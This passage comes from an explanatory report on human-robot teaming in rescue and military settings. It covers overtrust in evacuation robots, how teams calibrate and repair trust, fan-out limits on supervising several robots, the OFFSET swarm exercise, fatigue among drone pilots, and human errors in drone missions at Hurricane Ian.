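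Following the robot was also less foolish than it sounds. In the main experiment it pointed to a real exit, and a robot that gets lost on the way to a meeting room may still be able to guide people to an exit. The test with the dark room is better evidence of overtrust because people could see that the robot's advice was bad, but few people took part in it.

People also overtrust robots outside the laboratory, with no staged fire to hurry them. In *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) had a robot ask people going about their day to let it into a locked university dormitory. Ten of 14 groups did, and so did 16 of 21 individuals when the robot appeared to be delivering food. Fifteen of the individuals and groups thought the robot might be a bomb threat, and 13 of those 15 let it in anyway.

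### Crowds and later evacuation tests

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2016 experiment exactly, but later tests make its result look far from universal. Nayyar and Wagner, in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, ran an online simulation with 480 people. In some versions, a crowd ran towards one exit while the robot directed the participant to another, equally distant one. The robot either led the participant all the way or pointed them towards the next in a line of robots. These are the shares that followed the robot:

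| Situation | Robot leads all the way | Robots point the way |
|---|---|---|
| No crowd, no earlier mistake | 75% | 27% |
| No crowd, earlier mistake | 60% | 19% |
| Crowd going the other way, no earlier mistake | 45% | 2% |
| Crowd going the other way, earlier mistake | 12% | 3% |

An earlier mistake by the guide robot reduced the share of participants who followed it by 15 percentage points when they were alone and by 33 when there was a crowd to follow instead. This fits the idea that people are most likely to stop following a robot they doubt when they have another source of guidance. It may also help explain the 2016 result, since participants in the smoke-filled hallway had a robot to follow but no other people.

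Tests with physical robots have been inconclusive. Wagner reports that his laboratory had mixed success confirming its simulation results with real robots. He also describes another group's trial in which only about 12% of evacuees followed a physical robot. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) describes further trials with nearly 70 people and an unexpected smoke alarm, as well as a plan to add actors who ignore the robot. That would be a useful test because it would combine a physical robot with other people who disagree with it.

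Another explanation is that danger itself increases reliance. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that people under threat may hand responsibility for the decision to the robot. But the staged fire and the online tests differed in many other ways, including whether a physical robot, an experimenter or a crowd was present, so the effect of fear is hard to isolate.

Designers face a practical problem because some people may rely on a robot too much and others may rely on the same robot too little. In an evacuation, a lone office worker may follow it into a dead end, while a crowd may run past it towards a blocked exit.

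### Training, confidence and apologies

Letting people see a system fail before they depend on it can reduce overtrust. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), people used an automated aid to diagnose faults in a simulated spacecraft life-support system. Those who had seen the aid give wrong diagnoses during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, but still not completely. A fire service could do the same in training by hiding a mannequin where its robot's camera cannot see it. Telling crews that the robot sometimes misses people would probably do less, and would not teach them where to look.

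A robot can also display a confidence level with each report. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested this with 30 flying instructors in a simulator, using an aid that diagnosed ice on the aircraft. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half also saw its confidence level at each moment. The second group had fewer stalls caused by ice and were more willing to reverse a response that was not working.

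Displaying a robot's confidence can change how people rely on it without changing how much they trust it. When Munjal Desai and others (2013) had people work with a remote robot, the confidence display changed when they took control, regardless of their trust in the robot. This is encouraging because missions depend on people stepping in at the right time. But the displayed confidence has to be accurate. If a robot reports 90% confidence and is right only 60% of the time, the display will encourage people to rely on it too much.

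Apologies and promises can persuade people to follow a robot again even if it has not improved. In the 2015 online simulation of an office fire, the robot apologised to some of the people it had led on a detour, or promised them it would be a better guide. The message had no significant effect if the robot gave it on arrival at the meeting room, but giving it when the fire started brought the share who followed roughly back to the level for a robot that had made no mistake. An empty speech bubble did not, so distraction alone does not explain the effect.

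Robinette, Howard and Wagner conclude that a robot should save its apology until the person next has to decide whether to trust it. Their evidence for waiting is stronger for promises than for apologies, because the difference between early and late apologies was not statistically significant. They also excluded the 29% of participants who could not correctly recall the robot's message, so the results apply only to people who paid attention.

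*Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026), by contrast, cites a review in which apologies tended to work better soon after the failure. The review found that no strategy for repairing trust was consistently best. In another experiment, by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert, no strategy fully restored trust after three failures.

The most worrying result from the office fire is that the message "This exit is closer" also got people to follow the robot, although the exit was no closer than the marked one. People accepted the claim without checking it. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* also found, in a simulation, that explanations made people more likely to follow a robot against the movement of a crowd. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) wanted to find ways to guide people out, and a good explanation could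 save lives. But an explanation that raises reliance whether or not it is true does not improve calibration. A rescue service should judge a repair message by whether people follow the robot more when it is right and less when it is wrong.

### When a robot refuses a request

A robot can lose a person's trust without making a mistake. Suppose a firefighter calls a robot to help with a blaze while it is leading someone out of the building. The robot is right to stay with the evacuee, but the firefighter, who is in another room, knows only that it didn't come.

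Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, put 38 people in this position in a computer game that lasted about 20 minutes. Players searched a building and put out fires, some of which needed the robot's help. Halfway through, the robot refused to come for 30 seconds. Half the players saw the message "I'm busy." The others learned that the robot had to help someone evacuate first. Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 throughout the game:

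| Moment | "I'm busy" | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the refusal | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Just after the refusal | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| End of the game | 6.2 | 7.9 |

The explanation barely reduced the initial drop in trust, but trust then recovered almost completely, compared with only about halfway in the other group. This suggests that people need to see the robot return to work before they accept its reason for refusing. A designer who measured trust only at the moment of refusal would wrongly conclude that explanations are useless.

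The result is less clear on a longer trust questionnaire that players answered before and after the game. Average scores fell by 6.4 points without an explanation and 5.8 with one. Only the larger fall was statistically significant, but the two are so similar that they provide little evidence of a difference. "I'm busy" is also a rather rude reply, and a polite refusal without a reason might have done better. Players had to use the robot for some fires, so the game did not measure whether an explanation would make people choose to call it again.

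### Trust in teams that have just met

The players had a training session and 20 minutes to get used to their robot. A firefighter working with another agency's robot may have much less. Webb and Hunt call the result "swift trust", a provisional trust that people extend before they have experience of one another.

When people have little experience with a robot, they rely on other clues, such as the reputation of the service that supplied it, its certificates, its appearance, what they have heard about similar machines, and their own general tendency to trust. These clues are useful only if they reflect what the robot can do in the current situation. A certificate for driving over rubble, for example, doesn't show that a robot can find people in smoke.

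Swift trust can also disappear quickly. In an experiment that Webb and Hunt describe, 22 people each searched an area of about 200 square metres with two wheeled robots, and the researchers deliberately interrupted communication. One participant complained that the robot had not come to help and said, "If that was a real gas leak, I'd be dead." People liked having a robot stay near them, and some came to see it as part of the team, but a nearby robot that did not respond frustrated them more. So a robot may need some way, such as a light, to show the people beside it that it has lost its link.

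### Keeping trust good enough for the task

Webb and Hunt argue that teams should aim for trust that is good enough for the task, instead of always repairing it to its earlier level. They call this "satisficing", which means choosing an option that meets the need even if it isn't the best one. When trust is too low, the team can raise it, for example through an explanation, or lower the robot's autonomy so that the task requires less trust. When trust is too high for what the robot can do, the robot can warn people about its limits.

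Before a mission, the team would learn how the robot makes decisions and where it may fail, and would agree when its level of autonomy should change. A slow rover mapping an empty building might have full autonomy, while an unreliable drone near civilians would hand control to a person. If the robot had to choose between watching a building and helping a civilian leave, it would pass the decision to a person, because Webb and Hunt doubt that engineers can program a robot to settle such conflicts of values.

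During the mission, software would estimate how much the robot's teammates trust it, from signs such as how often they override it, and how far the robot should rely on them. The software would combine these signs in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities that it updates as evidence arrives. Afterwards, the team would review the logs and simulate what might have happened if the team had acted differently.

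Lowering the robot's autonomy is the most useful part of the proposal, because it can make a mission safer even if no one changes their mind about the robot. If a firefighter doubts the robot's casualty detector, she can look through its camera herself. But taking control requires her attention and a working link, and it helps only if she does the job better than the robot would. The CSIRO operators who took control of their robot in a cave did not do better, and rolled it over.

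The proposal is also riskier where it raises trust to meet the needs of the mission, because a team's need for its robot doesn't make the robot any better. If the software responded to low trust with a reassuring message, it could push people into relying on a machine they were right to doubt. Webb and Hunt allow for reducing trust as well as raising it, but nobody has yet tested the whole framework in a mission.

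It would also depend on measuring trust while people work. Asking them is the simplest method and worked in the firefighting game, but Webb and Hunt reject pop-up questions for dangerous missions. Sensors could record heart rate, sweating, brain activity or eye movements, but an ad hoc team is unlikely to be wearing them. The signals are also ambiguous. Webb and Hunt suggest heart rate could reveal how dangerous the surroundings are as well as how much someone trusts the robot, and in a fire it would be hard to tell the two apart.

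Movement may be easier to record. In the test with 22 people, changes in trust were correlated with how closely people's movements matched those of the robot they used most. Webb and Hunt hope that a loss of synchrony could give early warning of falling trust. But the sample was small, and rubble in a real building could also disrupt that synchrony.

Teams can measure reliance more directly than trust by recording when an operator accepts the robot's report, checks it or takes control. But an operator may stop intervening because she trusts the robot or because she is too busy with another one. The team also cannot know whether she was right to accept a report that a room was empty until someone searches it.

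## How many robots one person can supervise

Rescue services and armies want each operator to supervise several robots, so an operator will often be busy with one when another needs help. Fan-out is the number of robots one person can supervise effectively at once. Published figures for fan-out range from one to about a hundred, partly because researchers have counted different things.

### Estimating fan-out

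The usual estimate comes from Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, and needs two measurements. Neglect time is how long a robot performs acceptably while nobody attends to it. Interaction time is how long each intervention takes. Then:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a search robot explores for 120 seconds before it gets stuck, and the operator needs 30 seconds to free it. While it explores, she has time to help four others, so she can supervise five robots in total.

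Five robots, though, would take up all of her time, because each one needs 30 seconds of every 150, or 20%. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard she should have three robots, which would keep her busy 60% of the time, because a fourth would raise that to 80%. In the Swiss quarry test, the operator was busy for 78% of the mission with only four robots.

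Neglect time is also harder to measure than it looks. A robot that drives half as fast takes longer to reach the next obstacle, so its neglect time rises even though it gets less done. Olsen and Goodrich found that people often stepped in before the robot detected a problem, for example when they saw it heading into a dead end. Someone who distrusts the robot will step in even sooner.

*Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) therefore separates how long a robot can run by itself from how long its operator thinks it can. Suppose the operator in the example expects trouble after 60 seconds instead of 120. She checks each robot twice as often as she needs to, and her fan-out drops from five to three. If she expects trouble only after 180 seconds, each robot stands idle for a minute before she comes back to it. In a test with people, the two most common formulas both overestimated fan-out, and the paper's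 model predicted it better. Good trust calibration should let one person supervise more robots, even if the robots stay the same.

### When robots have to wait

Cummings and Mitchell correct the estimate for the time robots spend waiting for help. A robot may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because she hasn't noticed that it needs her. They add both kinds of waiting to interaction time:

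fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each robot in the example waits an average of 10 seconds, the 120 seconds of neglect time are divided by 40 instead of 30, and the estimate falls from five robots to four. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit, so a real operator may manage fewer.

They tested the correction on 12 people, most of them military officers or cadets, who each supervised four simulated aircraft on a strike mission. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with seven unexpected changes to the plan and one with 13. Waits in the queue averaged 35 seconds, while waits that happened because the operator had not noticed a problem averaged 264. The second kind made up 63% of all waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one.

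Including the waits lowered estimated fan-out by between 36% and 67%, depending on which of four software versions people used. The smallest drop came with the most automated version, which carried out the main actions itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. But the large gap between 35 and 264 seconds suggests that helping operators notice problems would do more than helping them solve problems faster.

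The estimate doesn't hold when several robots fail at once, because it assumes that they need help one at a time. If all five search robots stop together and each takes 30 seconds to free, the last one waits two minutes before the operator can start on it. Any repair that takes longer than expected delays every robot after it, and the operator has no spare time to catch up. Robots on the same team are also likely to fail together, because they share software and a radio network and work in the same smoke.

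Estimates that allow for people's limits tend to be low. In *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators*, Scholtz took into account the time operators needed to work out what was happening around a self-driving ground vehicle before they could help it. She concluded that one person could control two such vehicles in desert or woodland. *Should we get involved?* put the limit at three drones per operator, based on a surveillance simulation in which the operators were also simulated.

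Cummings and Mitchell review earlier simulations that range from one to 12 aircraft. The research base is also small. In *How many Robots is too many?*, Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski searched for work since 2000 on one person controlling several robots, and only 35 of the 658 records they found met their criteria.

### How many people one robot needs

Robin Murphy, a roboticist at Texas A&M University who has taken robots to disasters since 2001, and her colleague Jennifer Burke approached the problem from the other side. They asked how many people a robot needs if the team is to work safely in the field, and proposed this rule:

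people needed = vehicles + payloads + 1

A payload is equipment the vehicle carries for the mission, such as a camera. One drone with one camera therefore needs three people: one to fly it, one to study the pictures and one to watch over everyone's safety. Five such drones would need 11 people. If each drone had the same neglect and interaction times as the search robot, one person could supervise all five according to the fan-out formula.

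The answers differ so much because the fan-out formula is based on seconds of attention, while Murphy and Burke count roles that people must fill at the same time. A pilot may have spare seconds between corrections, but she can't use them to search video for a casualty and also watch the sky for helicopters. Murphy and Burke's rule is best treated as a starting point, since designers may be able to merge two roles or automate one if they can show this is safe.

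More autonomy raises fan-out but may not reduce the number of roles people must fill. In *Humans and Robots in Off-Normal Applications and Emergencies*, Murphy notes that many missions exist to give people a live view of a place they can't reach, so someone has to look at the pictures however well the robot drives itself. She also cites experiments in which two responders with one robot were nine times better at finding a victim than one responder with one robot. Adding a second robot instead would probably help much less.

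Her own teams have not always had three people per drone. At the Kilauea eruption in Hawaii in May 2018, two of the three squads had a pilot, a visual observer and a data manager, but the third had no data manager. At Hurricane Michael in Florida that October, most squads had a pilot and usually an observer.

During the Michael response, two neighbouring squads planned mapping flights over overlapping areas, and their drones reached the overlap at the same time and height. One squad saw the other's drone, changed altitude and broke off its flight. The near miss shows why someone should be watching the sky. But a single person planning both flights might have avoided the overlap, so adding people also adds coordination work.

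### One commander and a hundred robots

The strongest evidence that one person can supervise many robots comes from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a DARPA programme that tested swarms of small drones and ground robots at US Army urban training sites. The robots searched mock towns for coded tags that stood for enemy fighters, civilians, explosives and intelligence. At the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, researchers measured the workload of two people who took turns commanding one team's swarm. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can supervise a swarm of that size.

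The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that displayed a model of the town. Before each mission, the team wrote a plan and refined it in simulation. The commander then launched the plan in phases and, for anything it didn't cover, picked a "tactic" from a menu, such as surveying the outside of a building. Software could then choose nearby robots with suitable cameras, and the robots planned their own routes. Drones with low batteries flew back by themselves. In an announcement from Oregon State University, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes small adjustments.

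Operators can supervise such numbers by giving orders to groups. The operator in the earlier example could supervise five robots that each needed her for 30 seconds at a time. If each 30-second order went to a group of 20, she could supervise 100 robots with the same attention. This works only while the group can carry out its order, because a robot that gets stuck may need an order of its own.

During each shift, sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and the noise in the room. Software used these readings to estimate the commander's workload every five seconds on a scale from 0 to 100, with overload starting at 60. On the main test days, the swarms had 81 to 93 real vehicles and 30 to 125 simulated ones. Across 12 shifts, four of them entirely simulated because of rain, about 3% of the estimates (377 of 12,181) were in the overload range.

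Overload was much more common when the commander was in a hurry. On the day official visitors came to watch, the plan was to launch all 91 real vehicles at once and keep as many as possible moving. In the first 35 minutes, 16% of the estimates were overloads, compared with 5% after most of the visitors had left. The longest overload lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds and came shortly after they left, while the commander was trying to work out which vehicles were still active and which drones needed new batteries. The highest peak also came while the commander was checking the vehicles' status. This fits Cummings and Mitchell's finding that keeping track of the robots is the supervisor's hardest job.

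The 3% figure is less precise than it looks. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers used a fixed average for visual workload, which could not capture short bursts of overload. One commander considered visual workload the largest part of the job. The noise meter also failed during every shift. Stress may have raised the estimates, since it increases heart rate and breathing even in someone sitting still.

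Both commanders had also worked on the project since 2017 and helped to build the system. In one shift, the display failed to show an order, and the commander repaired the software during the mission, which an ordinary soldier could not have done. In the same shift, the mobile network kept failing for the first hour and a half, and each time the team restarted it, they had to restart every vehicle too. The fan-out formula does not account for simultaneous failures like these.

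Many other people kept the swarm running. Some watched for safety, some changed batteries, one ran the software that relayed the commander's orders, and another walked through the launch area with a device that "revived" drones knocked out in the exercise. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team that divided the work into five roles. Its commander followed the mission, but a swarm operator gave the swarm its direct orders, helped by a "health engineer" who monitored the network and the robots. A field operations officer and support staff handled the equipment.

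OFFSET is therefore good evidence that one expert can direct about a hundred robots, but Murphy and Burke's question about the size of the whole crew still applies. The study also measured workload, not how much the swarm achieved. Olsen and Goodrich suggest finding fan-out by adding robots until the team stops improving. Nobody did that at Fort Campbell, where the missions changed along with the swarm, so a hundred robots may have found little more than 50 would have.

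It is also unclear who counts as a supervisor in a newer DARPA demonstration, held at Fort Knox in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* describes an operator sending four self-driving ground vehicles to look for a simulated enemy. OKdiario's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox* adds that more than one operator watched the vehicles' movements and communications from a room. DARPA plans another test with serving soldiers in December.

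### The 13-soldier simulation

The Army Research Laboratory also tested a smaller but more varied formation in a study dated 30 September 2026. Thirteen soldiers spent two weeks in a simulation with a crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles, an advanced aircraft and a shared set of small drones launched from other vehicles. People controlled the opposing force. According to Military Times, the soldiers adapted quickly, coordinated well and reported a stable workload as the missions became more complex.

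The result is encouraging for teamwork but provides little evidence about fan-out, because 13 people shared a small formation. The ratings may have stayed stable because the harder missions added little work, or because two weeks of practice made up for the extra difficulty.

People's ratings of their own workload can also miss overload. On the visitors' day at Fort Campbell, the commander's answers gave a workload score of 39 out of 100 when the sensors gave 61. The two scales may not match exactly, but the commander was certainly busy. Similarly, in the Army's simulated tests of eight controllers for remotely driven vehicles, some soldiers preferred one controller but did better with another, according to EIN Presswire's *Tactical Behavior Research Laboratory serves as bridge between Soldier and system*.

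### Fatigue among drone pilots

The fan-out formula does not account for operator fatigue. Texas A&M University reports that researchers tracked the heart rate and reactions of 16 experienced drone pilots at Hurricane Harvey in 2017, and at Kilauea and Hurricane Michael a year later. By the third day of each deployment, the pilots were more tired than normal. After one day at Harvey, their impairment was equivalent to a blood alcohol level of 0.05%, above the legal limit of 0.04% for pilots of crewed aircraft.

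At Kilauea, the team worked for more than 24 hours on 17 and 18 May, close to deafening explosions and often in respirators. Murphy describes two mistakes from that week. A crew flew one mapping mission three times because the drone had not recorded its pictures properly on the first two flights. On another flight, a drone hovered without taking pictures until its pilot found an altitude limit left in the settings from an earlier job.

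In both cases, the drone was supposed to fly and take pictures automatically, so the people had little flying to do but still had to set it up correctly. Murphy blames lack of sleep, which is plausible, though she allows that the first problem could have been a software fault. A rested pilot can also forget a setting.

The pilots at Michael had the most regular hours and were less tired, although they still made some errors. But in *Best Practices to Reduce Fatigue in Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems Pilots* (2023), Peres, Murphy and Ranjana Mehta report that all 16 pilots became tired early, even with regular shifts and sleep, and never really recovered. In an overnight exercise, they also found that skill errors in handling the drones' data became more frequent as the night went on.

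None of the errors in the three disasters did serious harm, and 16 pilots are too few to show the effect of a given amount of sleep loss. Still, these pilots were mostly flying one drone at a time. A manager who gives a tired pilot five drones because the formula allows it would be using an interaction time measured on a rested person.

### Why supervisors take over badly

A person supervising very capable robots may have too little to do. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate the easy parts of a job and leave people the parts nobody could automate. The operator then has to notice and handle the hardest situations with little practice, and people's attention slips after about half an hour of watching a display on which almost nothing happens. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automatic systems may need the most investment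 in operator training.

Fan-out estimates can hide this problem. Suppose engineers improve the search robot until it runs for an hour without help. If each intervention still took 30 seconds, one person could supervise 121 robots. But after an hour, she no longer remembers where that robot was going or what it had tried. If she needs five minutes to find out and solve the problem, she can supervise only 13. Improving the robot has helped a great deal, but far less than it would have if interventions had stayed at 30 seconds.

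Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) tested what happens when automation fails. Volunteers made navigation decisions for a car journey with help from an advisory system, whose level of control varied between groups. When the system stopped working, people who had relied on it took longer over their next decision than people who had been deciding for themselves. Those with full automation understood the situation less well than the others, even though they had seen the same information. These effects were smaller at intermediate levels of automation.

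Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014) found the same trade-off in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but reduced situation awareness and made people worse at coping when the automation failed. The harm was most likely once the automation moved from analysing information to choosing what to do. For the firefighter's robot, this would favour software that points out a likely casualty over software that also decides which room to search next.

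Laboratory results of this kind may not carry over to experts. Jamieson and Skraaning later looked for the trade-off among licensed nuclear operators in a realistic control-room simulator and did not find it. There is little evidence from rescue work that could help settle the question. *Robots in Crisis and Disaster Management*, a 2026 review, found that tests of shared control and similar interfaces usually involved few people or simplified tasks. The review recommends longer studies with responders that measure missed events and how well people take back control. OFFSET can't provide this evidence either, because the software never classed its commanders as having too little to do.

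### Filtering, scheduling, relief and practice

Filtering alerts is the most direct way to save a supervisor's attention. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues point out in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (2010) that the usual estimate of fan-out leaves out false alarms. If the operator in the running example spent 10 seconds dismissing one false alarm per robot between repairs, her fan-out would drop by one robot, just as it did with 10 seconds of waiting.

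Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley reported in 2007 that an aid prone to false alarms harmed performance more than one prone to misses. The false alarms made people both less ready to respond to an alarm and less willing to rely on the aid when it was silent.

However, a stricter filter will hide some real problems, and unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting in Cummings and Mitchell's test. For this reason, the CSIRO team in the Subterranean Challenge accepted many false detections and had the operator sort them. A reasonable compromise is to filter alerts by how serious their consequences are, so that a robot interrupts the operator for a possible casualty but only lists a slow battery charge on the screen.

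Software that schedules the supervisor's attention has had mixed results. One version of Cummings and Mitchell's software searched the next 15 minutes for moments when several aircraft would need the operator at once, highlighted them and suggested moving a deadline. The three people who used it fixated on perfecting the schedule and lost track of what the aircraft were currently doing. In the harder session, they could not keep up with four aircraft. The suggestions contributed to the problem because fixing one clash sometimes created another.

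Software may do better if it responds to the operator's current workload. Adams and colleagues describe an earlier laboratory test in which software used workload estimates like those from OFFSET to adjust how much automation a person had while supervising a simulated aircraft. Performance improved, but the test involved only one aircraft. The method is also less reliable in a disaster, because stress and exertion affect the signals used to estimate workload.

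Relief shifts deal with fatigue, although nobody has properly tested them for drone crews. Peres, Murphy and Mehta recommend keeping a squad in reserve when night flights are possible, giving unfamiliar equipment to the most experienced pilots, and having pilots swap places with observers between flights. They also recommend that crews practise checklists until they can follow them without much thought when tired.

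The lower fatigue at Michael supports regular hours, but the work there was also easier than at Kilauea. Shifts may need to be short when the work is intense. During a two-hour shift on visitors' day at Fort Campbell, the commander's fatigue rating rose from 18 to 67 out of 100. But after each change of shift, the new supervisor starts without knowing what the robots have been doing. Relieving supervisors also takes more people, which offsets some of the staff savings expected from a high fan-out.

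Practice in manual control has better experimental support. In 1996, Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy had people monitor an automated system in a flight simulation. Those who took over the task by hand for about ten minutes partway through later detected more of the automation's failures than those who only watched. Bainbridge had similarly suggested that operators take manual control for a short time in every shift.

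A team can rarely spare ten minutes for hand driving in the middle of a search, because the other robots would have to wait, but it can practice beforehand. On the first night at Kilauea, a pilot who had not flown that model of drone for more than a month flew it with a new thermal camera near power lines that were hard to see. On the second flight, electromagnetic interference made the drone change direction at random, so the pilot had to work harder to navigate. The mission succeeded, but Murphy recommends setting aside a place where operators can warm up before they fly.

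## Fitting robots into rescue services and military units

A rescue commander wants pictures of a particular place, in a usable form, before deciding where to send crews. Even a rested, practised pilot who flies the drone perfectly can fail to provide them. Many failures occur in how the robot's crew and the organisation around it work together, before take-off or after landing.

### From a commander's request to a decision

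Hurricane Ian struck Florida on 28 September 2022. Over the following week, squads from police forces, fire services, universities and an insurance company flew drones for the incident commander, the person in charge of the response. Manzini, Murphy and Merrick (2023), in *Quantitative Data Analysis*, count 281 flights on 44 missions, the most flights documented at any disaster up to then. In the first four days, every mission was a quick survey of damage and of people who might need help. Murphy, Manzini and Peres, in *Analysis Of Human Errors In Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, examined the logs of those 34 missions. A mission went through these steps, and squads made mistakes at most of them:

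| Step | What should happen | What went wrong at Ian |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Each morning, the commander lists the places where pictures are needed. | The logs record no errors here. |
| Tasking | The task force leader turns the list into missions, briefs the squads and gives each a slip with the mission's name and data format. | One squad accepted a mapping job it had not trained for. Another surveyed a pier that nobody had asked about. |
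| Set-up | The squad drives to the site and configures the drone. | On ten missions, squads did not switch on a file that records where the drone has flown. |
| Flight | The drone collects the pictures. | On three missions, the camera pointed the wrong way and the pilot did not notice. |
| Checking | The squad inspects the data before leaving. | One squad did not notice that its drone had recorded nothing. |
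| Delivery | Data managers at the base copy the files, edit the video and stitch pictures into maps. | Squads had misnamed the files from 26 missions. |
| Decision | The commander uses the results to plan the next day. | Some data came too late for the evening planning. |

(The paper gives 27 missions with misnamed files, but its list includes one of them twice.)

Delivery was slow partly because the hurricane area had too little wireless capacity, so data managers had to drive hard drives to universities and emergency centres with fast connections. Driving can still move data faster than a radio link. A mission produced 8.5 gigabytes on average, and delivering 8 gigabytes by car in an hour is equivalent to using a link of about 18 megabits per second. About one mission in 20 produced more than 60 gigabytes, and sending 60 gigabytes in an hour would require a link of 133 megabits per second.

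The drawback is that the data arrives in one batch. On 1 October, squads flew 14 missions, and most returned in the late afternoon. If one data manager needed ten minutes to sort each mission's files, nobody would open the last squad's data for more than two hours.

### The 51 errors

Three of the 34 missions had no recorded errors, 27 delivered late or degraded data, and four failed. Murphy and her colleagues counted 51 human errors, none of which caused a crash. They classified 35 as procedural errors, such as misnaming files or skipping a check, and 16 as skill errors in configuring or controlling the drone.

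The most common error, an incorrect file name, was minor. A data manager could fix one quickly, and the harm came from having to fix so many at once. Four of the 27 degraded missions lacked only the file that records the drone's path. The paper does not report how late the data was or whether it would have changed the commander's decisions, so the count of 27 degraded missions out of 34 probably overstates the damage.

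In one of the four failures, the squad forgot to start recording. In the other three, a software bug tilted the camera after take-off. The drones flew the correct path and took pictures at the correct intervals, but the pictures were useless for mapping because the camera was not pointing straight down. Each failure delayed by a day the survey of a large area that the commander urgently wanted to see. The pilots could have spotted the tilt on their screens, but Murphy and her colleagues fear that they assumed everything was working because the navigation was.

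That explanation is plausible, but whether these three failures were human errors is debatable. Manzini and colleagues had earlier listed the same bug as a technological failure and named only two human failures in the whole week. They also put the tilt at about 45 degrees, which is harder to notice than the view of the horizon that the later paper describes. The total of 51 therefore depends heavily on what the researchers count as an error and whom they hold responsible.

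### Why autonomous flight did not remove errors

Squads flew some missions by hand and others with software that controlled both the drone and its camera. Three missions used both methods and appear in both columns here:

| | Autonomous flight | Manual flight |
|---|---|---|
| Missions | 20 | 17 |
| Procedural errors | 22 | 13 |
| Skill errors | 4 | 12 |
| Failed missions | 3 | 1 |

The error rates were almost the same, at 1.3 per mission for autonomous flight and 1.5 for manual flight. Autonomy could not have prevented most of the 51 errors, because 13 happened during preparation and 35 after landing, when somebody still has to check and label the memory card. Only three happened in the air, although the paper apparently counts the tilted cameras under preparation, and pilots could have caught those in flight.

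There were fewer skill errors with autonomous flight, but this doesn't show that the software helped, because ten of the manual errors were failures to switch on the file that records the drone's path. Squads made more procedural errors with autonomous flight, but they flew most of the autonomous missions on the last two days, when far more data was coming in, so the increase doesn't show that autonomy made them careless.

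Murphy and her colleagues conclude that engineers should spend less effort on making drones fly themselves and more on supporting the work before and after the flight. They suggest software that helps a squad configure the drone for its mission, remember what the commander asked for and troubleshoot problems. A program that named each file from the mission slip would eliminate the most common error.

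### Why more training may not be enough

Every squad had trained for disasters or worked at one within the past 12 months, and had learned the rules for checking and delivering data. The task force leader went over the rules again at the start, and each mission came with a written reminder. The squads still broke them, so Murphy and her colleagues doubt lack of training was the cause.

They blame a clash between disaster work and everyday habits. A police drone team that streams live video to officers at a scene has little reason to check a recording before leaving or to label it for people outside the team. At a disaster, the same team must follow another agency's rules. Manufacturers' checklists cover flight safety but often leave out data handling.

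Yet the paper also recommends broader or more frequent joint training. The two positions are compatible if squads need to practise the shared rules until they become a habit, and one exercise a year is not enough for that. The study cannot test this because it did not include squads with different amounts of practice.

Procedural errors rose from five in six missions on the first day to 13 in nine missions on the fourth. If unfamiliar rules were the cause, the squads should have improved over time, so the researchers suspect fatigue, which affected drone pilots at earlier disasters. New arrivals could also explain the increase. The number of organisations flying doubled from five to ten on the third day, and police squads, which had no recorded errors in the first two days, made 22 in the next two.

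The logs can't settle the question because the data managers kept them to run the operation, not to study mistakes. They show which data reached the base in bad condition, but seldom why, and they reflect a pilot's error in flight only if it spoiled the data, so the true number of errors is probably higher. Two of the paper's authors were also the data managers who had to correct the files, so they saw delivery problems closely but had a poor view of everything else. When they tried to question pilots while the data was copying, the pilots complained to the task force leader that the questions wasted their time.

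### Sharing the sky with crewed aircraft

Squads at Ian also frequently had to stop flying because a crewed aircraft was working nearby. If a drone pilot first notices a helicopter two kilometres away, approaching at 50 metres per second, it will arrive in 40 seconds. A drone at 120 metres that descends at three metres per second needs all of that time to land. Pilots who rely on seeing and avoiding each other have almost no margin, so organisers try to keep the aircraft apart in advance.

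One method is to give drones and crewed aircraft separate blocks of airspace. Murphy reports that flight restrictions kept drones below 200 feet (about 60 metres) at Hurricane Michael in 2018, compared with 1,000 feet at the Kilauea eruption earlier that year. A low ceiling slows mapping because the width of ground a camera covers is proportional to its height, so a drone at 200 feet needs twice as many passes as one at 400. The ceiling also confines all the drones to a thin layer of air, where they are more likely to meet each other.

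A shared flight plan deals with that second problem. Each squad tells a coordinator where it will fly, at what height and when. Two flights can collide only if their location, height and time all overlap, so changing any one of these prevents a collision. A coordinator with both squads' plans on one map could have prevented the near miss between two drones at Michael before either took off.

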